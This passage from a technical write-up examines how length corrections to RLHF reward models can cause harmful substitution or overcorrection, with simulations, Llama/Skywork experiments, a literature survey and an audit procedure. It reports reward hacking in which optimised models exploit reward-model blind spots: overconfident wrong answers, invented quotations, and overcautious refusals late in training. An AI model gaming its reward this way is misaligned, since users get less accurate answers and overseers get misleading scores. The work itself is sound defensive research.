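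If the score is a curved function of length, the measured reliance on length also depends on which answers are in the audit data. In one simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, lowering the average length in the audit data by 1.5 standard deviations changed the measured reliance from 1.0 to −1.4, so the correction added a reward for length instead of removing one.

### Six possible outcomes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting language model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained and starting models' probabilities differ. The optimal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Lamparth and colleagues compare the optimal models for the original and corrected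 scores, and classify the correction by how the true reward and the surface features it did not target change.

| True reward after the correction | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

No score computed from audit data can always tell success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection apart, even if the developer knows the true reward of every audit answer. The proof is a short example with three features: length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the original score is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from that score. In the audit data, the features are independent and normally distributed.

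Suppose four starting language models differ only in how the features correlate in their answers. Training on a score with weights $w$ moves the average features by $\Sigma w/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the feature covariance in the starting model's answers. Removing a weight of 1 on length therefore changes average confidence by $-\rho_{\ell c}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\rho_{\ell q}/\beta$, where $\rho_{\ell c}$ and $\rho_{\ell q}$ are length's correlations with confidence and quality.

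| $\rho_{\ell c}$ | $\rho_{\ell q}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | $+0.5/\beta$ | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | $-0.5/\beta$ | $+0.5/\beta$ | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $-0.5/\beta$ | $-0.1/\beta$ | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $-0.5/\beta$ | Overcorrection |

The audit data, scores and correction are the same in all four rows, so any benchmark computed from them gives the same result for each row.

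Confidence goes down in both rows where it changes. The definition counts any change in an untargeted surface feature, including a welcome one. Removing a reward for length makes answers more confident only if the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident, for example because they hedge more. A developer should therefore look at the direction of each change as well as its size.

To tell the outcomes apart, it is enough to compare answers optimised for the original score with answers optimised for the corrected score, measuring the average true reward and the average of each surface feature in both sets. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The practical difficulty is producing and judging those answers.

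The proof holds only if the audit answers differ from what the starting model writes. If they come from that model, a developer can weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ and estimate the optimised averages without training. But if the scores $r$ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2\beta$, the effective sample size is only about 1.8% ($e^{-4}$) of the number of answers.

Rankings also don't reflect the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged but affects training in the same way as doubling $\beta$. A correction usually changes the spread of the scores, so a change in the trained model may come from the new scale rather than from which features the score rewards.

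Audit scores can still be informative, even though the theorem shows that they can fail to separate these outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-N answers, as judged by another reward model, and 0.61 with answer quality after reinforcement learning. Benchmark accuracy is a reasonable way to discard bad reward models, but it can't establish that a particular correction worked.

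### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that already penalised verbose maths solutions. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score. They trained four models at each setting for 600 steps, then tested them on new prompts, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, each model also stated the probability that its answer was right.

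| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

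The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and MMLU scores showed no harm. But the models gave more wrong answers on TriviaQA, stated slightly more confidence in them, and became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain them. Agreement with the user showed no significant trend.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at the strongest penalty as harmful substitution of confidence for length. The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for substitution. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but only 4 of those 19 points came from higher confidence, and they did not test whether the trained models relied more on confidence to earn reward. Shorter answers may also have directly reduced accuracy, if they left out facts that would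 have helped the models answer. That would matter less on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest penalty is wide, from 29% to 52%. The experiment also used only one reward model, one starting model and one set of training prompts.

A shift towards confidence is still plausible. Fein and colleagues found that overconfidence, like length and sycophancy, persists as a bias in high-quality reward models, and some reward models score a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one. If hedging adds words, a model optimised under a length penalty will drop the hedges first.

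Optimisation could also exploit features other than confidence. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested the same Skywork model on rewrites that kept length fixed. For 10 of 17 attributes, it rewarded a change that a strong language model judged to make the text worse, such as inventing a quotation from an official or putting triple spaces between words. In another experiment, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues applied a length penalty to three other language models. Quality still declined late in training, this time through overcautious refusals.

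A model's agreement with the user can also vary with the length of its answer. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who described a conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the prompt and the model (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement. However, when the models gave a separate one-word verdict, siding with the user was not reliably associated with the length of the full answer, so the result depends on the measure of agreement.

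### A calibration that worked only on average

Lamparth and colleagues also used five reward models to retest two published length corrections, the projection method of Fein and colleagues and a 2025 calibration by Huang and colleagues. The calibration fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. For each prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers and the reward model chose the one it scored highest.

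Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled, the calibration cut the average size of the reward–length correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation's average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the calibration's effect on each model. The length-adjusted win rate compares answers chosen by the calibrated model with those chosen by the original, so 50% means no difference.

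| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before | Within-prompt correlation, after | Win rate | Maths accuracy, before | Maths accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
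| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8% | 66.2% |

The correlation changed sign for all three Skywork models, probably because the fitted curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. If reward rises by 0.3 per unit of length across the pooled answers but only by 0.1 within a prompt, subtracting the pooled slope leaves a slope of −0.2 within the prompt. On the maths problems, the calibration instead left all five within-prompt correlations positive. Hard problems probably produce long solutions with low scores, so the pooled curve slopes down and subtracting it rewards length.

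The size of the remaining correlation didn't predict the damage. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, for example, had the largest reversal but the best win rate of the five models. Most of the win rates are within two points of 50%, and Lamparth and colleagues used the same default calibration setting for every model. The projection method did better, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4% for four of the models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B it did worse than the calibration, at 46.2%, even though it had reduced that model's within-prompt correlation almost to zero.

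### What published corrections have measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing bias and found that none reported enough to establish success by the survey's definition. In five, including the two they retested, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Another twelve, including ODIN, FiMi-RM, Crome and the counterfactual training of Kim and colleagues, reported better answers after optimisation but did not measure enough of the untargeted features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen, including PRISM and the pair weights from *Patterning in Practice*, did not isolate the correction's effect on optimised answers.

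This finding concerns missing measurements and doesn't show how often corrections fail. The standard is also demanding, because a correction that improves answers and happens to make them less sycophantic would count as contaminated. Still, none of the surveyed works measured confidence, one of the features a length correction is most likely to change, after optimisation.

### Dropping length from a sparse model

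The theory's correction does not change the other weights. A developer of a sparse model would more likely drop length from the candidate features and refit, which lets the other weights change. No experiment here tested refitting on a sparse reward model, but a small calculation suggests what to expect.

In the earlier example, the noisy rating has a reliability of 0.25, and length has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality. Another candidate feature, the number of paragraphs, has a correlation of 0.8 with length and is related to quality only through length, so its correlation with quality is $0.8\times0.6=0.48$. While length is among the candidates, the number of paragraphs gets no weight at any penalty. Once length is active, the slope in the direction of paragraphs is always $0.8\lambda$, which is below the threshold $\lambda$. The selected set therefore shows no sign of a second bias.

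After the developer removes length, the number of paragraphs becomes the best remaining evidence for the quality that the rating misses. Without a penalty, its weight is

$$\frac{0.48\,(1-0.25)}{1-0.25\times0.48^2}\approx0.38 .$$

With an L1 penalty it enters at $\lambda\approx0.47$, just after the rating enters at 0.5.

The next table gives the unpenalised weights and the effect of best-of-16. If the quantities are jointly normal, best-of-16 raises each quantity's average by 1.77 standard deviations (the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws) times its correlation with the score.

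| Surface features available | Weight on length | Weight on paragraphs | Weight on rating | Rise in length | Rise in paragraphs | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and paragraphs | 0.49 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.21 |
| Paragraphs only | – | 0.38 | 0.41 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Neither | – | – | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Dropping length from the reward model makes the chosen answers shorter, but they have more paragraphs and lower quality, which is harmful substitution. Best-of-16 selection still raises length by 1.21 standard deviations, because answers with many paragraphs tend to be long. Logistic loss would give smaller weights in the same ratio, so best-of-16 would choose the same answers.

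Dropping both surface features lowers quality further in this test, because length and paragraph count are useful evidence of quality as long as they keep their usual relation to it. Dropping them makes sense only if a language model learns to break that relation. In the refitted model, adding paragraphs without improving the answer raises the score by 0.38 per standard deviation, while improving true quality at the same number of paragraphs raises it by only 0.20. Best-of-N on ordinary drafts won't reveal much of this problem.

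The number of paragraphs replaces length because the quality rating is noisy. If quality were measured perfectly, the number of paragraphs would get zero weight in an unpenalised fit once length is removed. With a penalty, it would also stay out in the earlier example with three perfectly measured attributes, because its irrepresentable sum would be $0.8\times1.2=0.96$, just below the limit of 1. Measuring quality better therefore helps more than removing surface features one by one.

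### A test procedure

The following test applies the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues to a sparse model.

1. Remove the surface feature, refit on the same pairs, and compare all the weights. Also compare the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of answers. The correction fails here if another surface feature enters, or if its weight grows by more than it varies between refits on resampled pairs. A changed standard deviation isn't a failure, but the developer should rescale the scores before using them for reinforcement learning.
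2. Have at least two source models from different families write, say, 64 answers to each of a set of new prompts. Let the old and new reward models choose from the same answers. The correction fails if the average of the removed feature hardly changes, or if the new model's choices are better with one source model and worse with the other.
3. Compare the chosen answers on length, stated confidence and agreement with the user, along with any other surface feature on the candidate list. To measure confidence, ask for a probability with each factual answer. To measure agreement, include prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The correction fails if an untargeted feature moves in an unwanted direction by more than sampling error.
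4. Check whether the chosen answers are correct, using a program, an answer key or people who don't see the scores. The correction fails if accuracy falls by more than sampling error. If no other surface feature moved, the likely cause is overcorrection. The developer can then remove only part of the original weight, for example a quarter or a half. If some partial correction improves on the original model, the full one went too far. If none does, the feature was probably carrying information about quality.

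The source models should differ because a language model that shares a reward model's pretraining may be able to exploit the reward model's blind spots. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes this risk, which arises because reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors. For a sparse model built on Llama's hidden coordinates, only one of the two source models should be a Llama. *BiasReducer* (2026) combines corrections for several attributes and tests a corrected Mistral reward model with two different source models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, under both best-of-N and GRPO.

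The correctness check has to be independent of the reward model. *Whether or Where?* (2026) develops a diagnostic for reward hacking in best-of-N and likewise presents it as a pre-deployment audit that still needs independent verification against the ground truth. The correctness check also has to cover the kind of task on which performance could fall, since a developer who had checked only MMLU would have approved the length penalty.

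The number of prompts limits what the test can detect. If the two reward models' choices differ in correctness on 10% of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about one percentage point, so a loss of less than two points could go unnoticed. Tracking many features can cause false alarms, because one of them will sometimes cross its threshold by chance. Repeating the test on new prompts is an easy way to check for this.

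Passing shows only that the correction caused no detectable substitution among the features the developer measured. A bias can move to a feature that nobody listed, and averages can hide a change that affects only a few answers. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so people have to judge it, and they may favour the same surface features as the original annotators. Best-of-64 searches much less widely than reinforcement learning. If the reward model will train a language model, the developer should repeat the third and fourth steps after a short training run with each source model, and again whenever the starting model changes.
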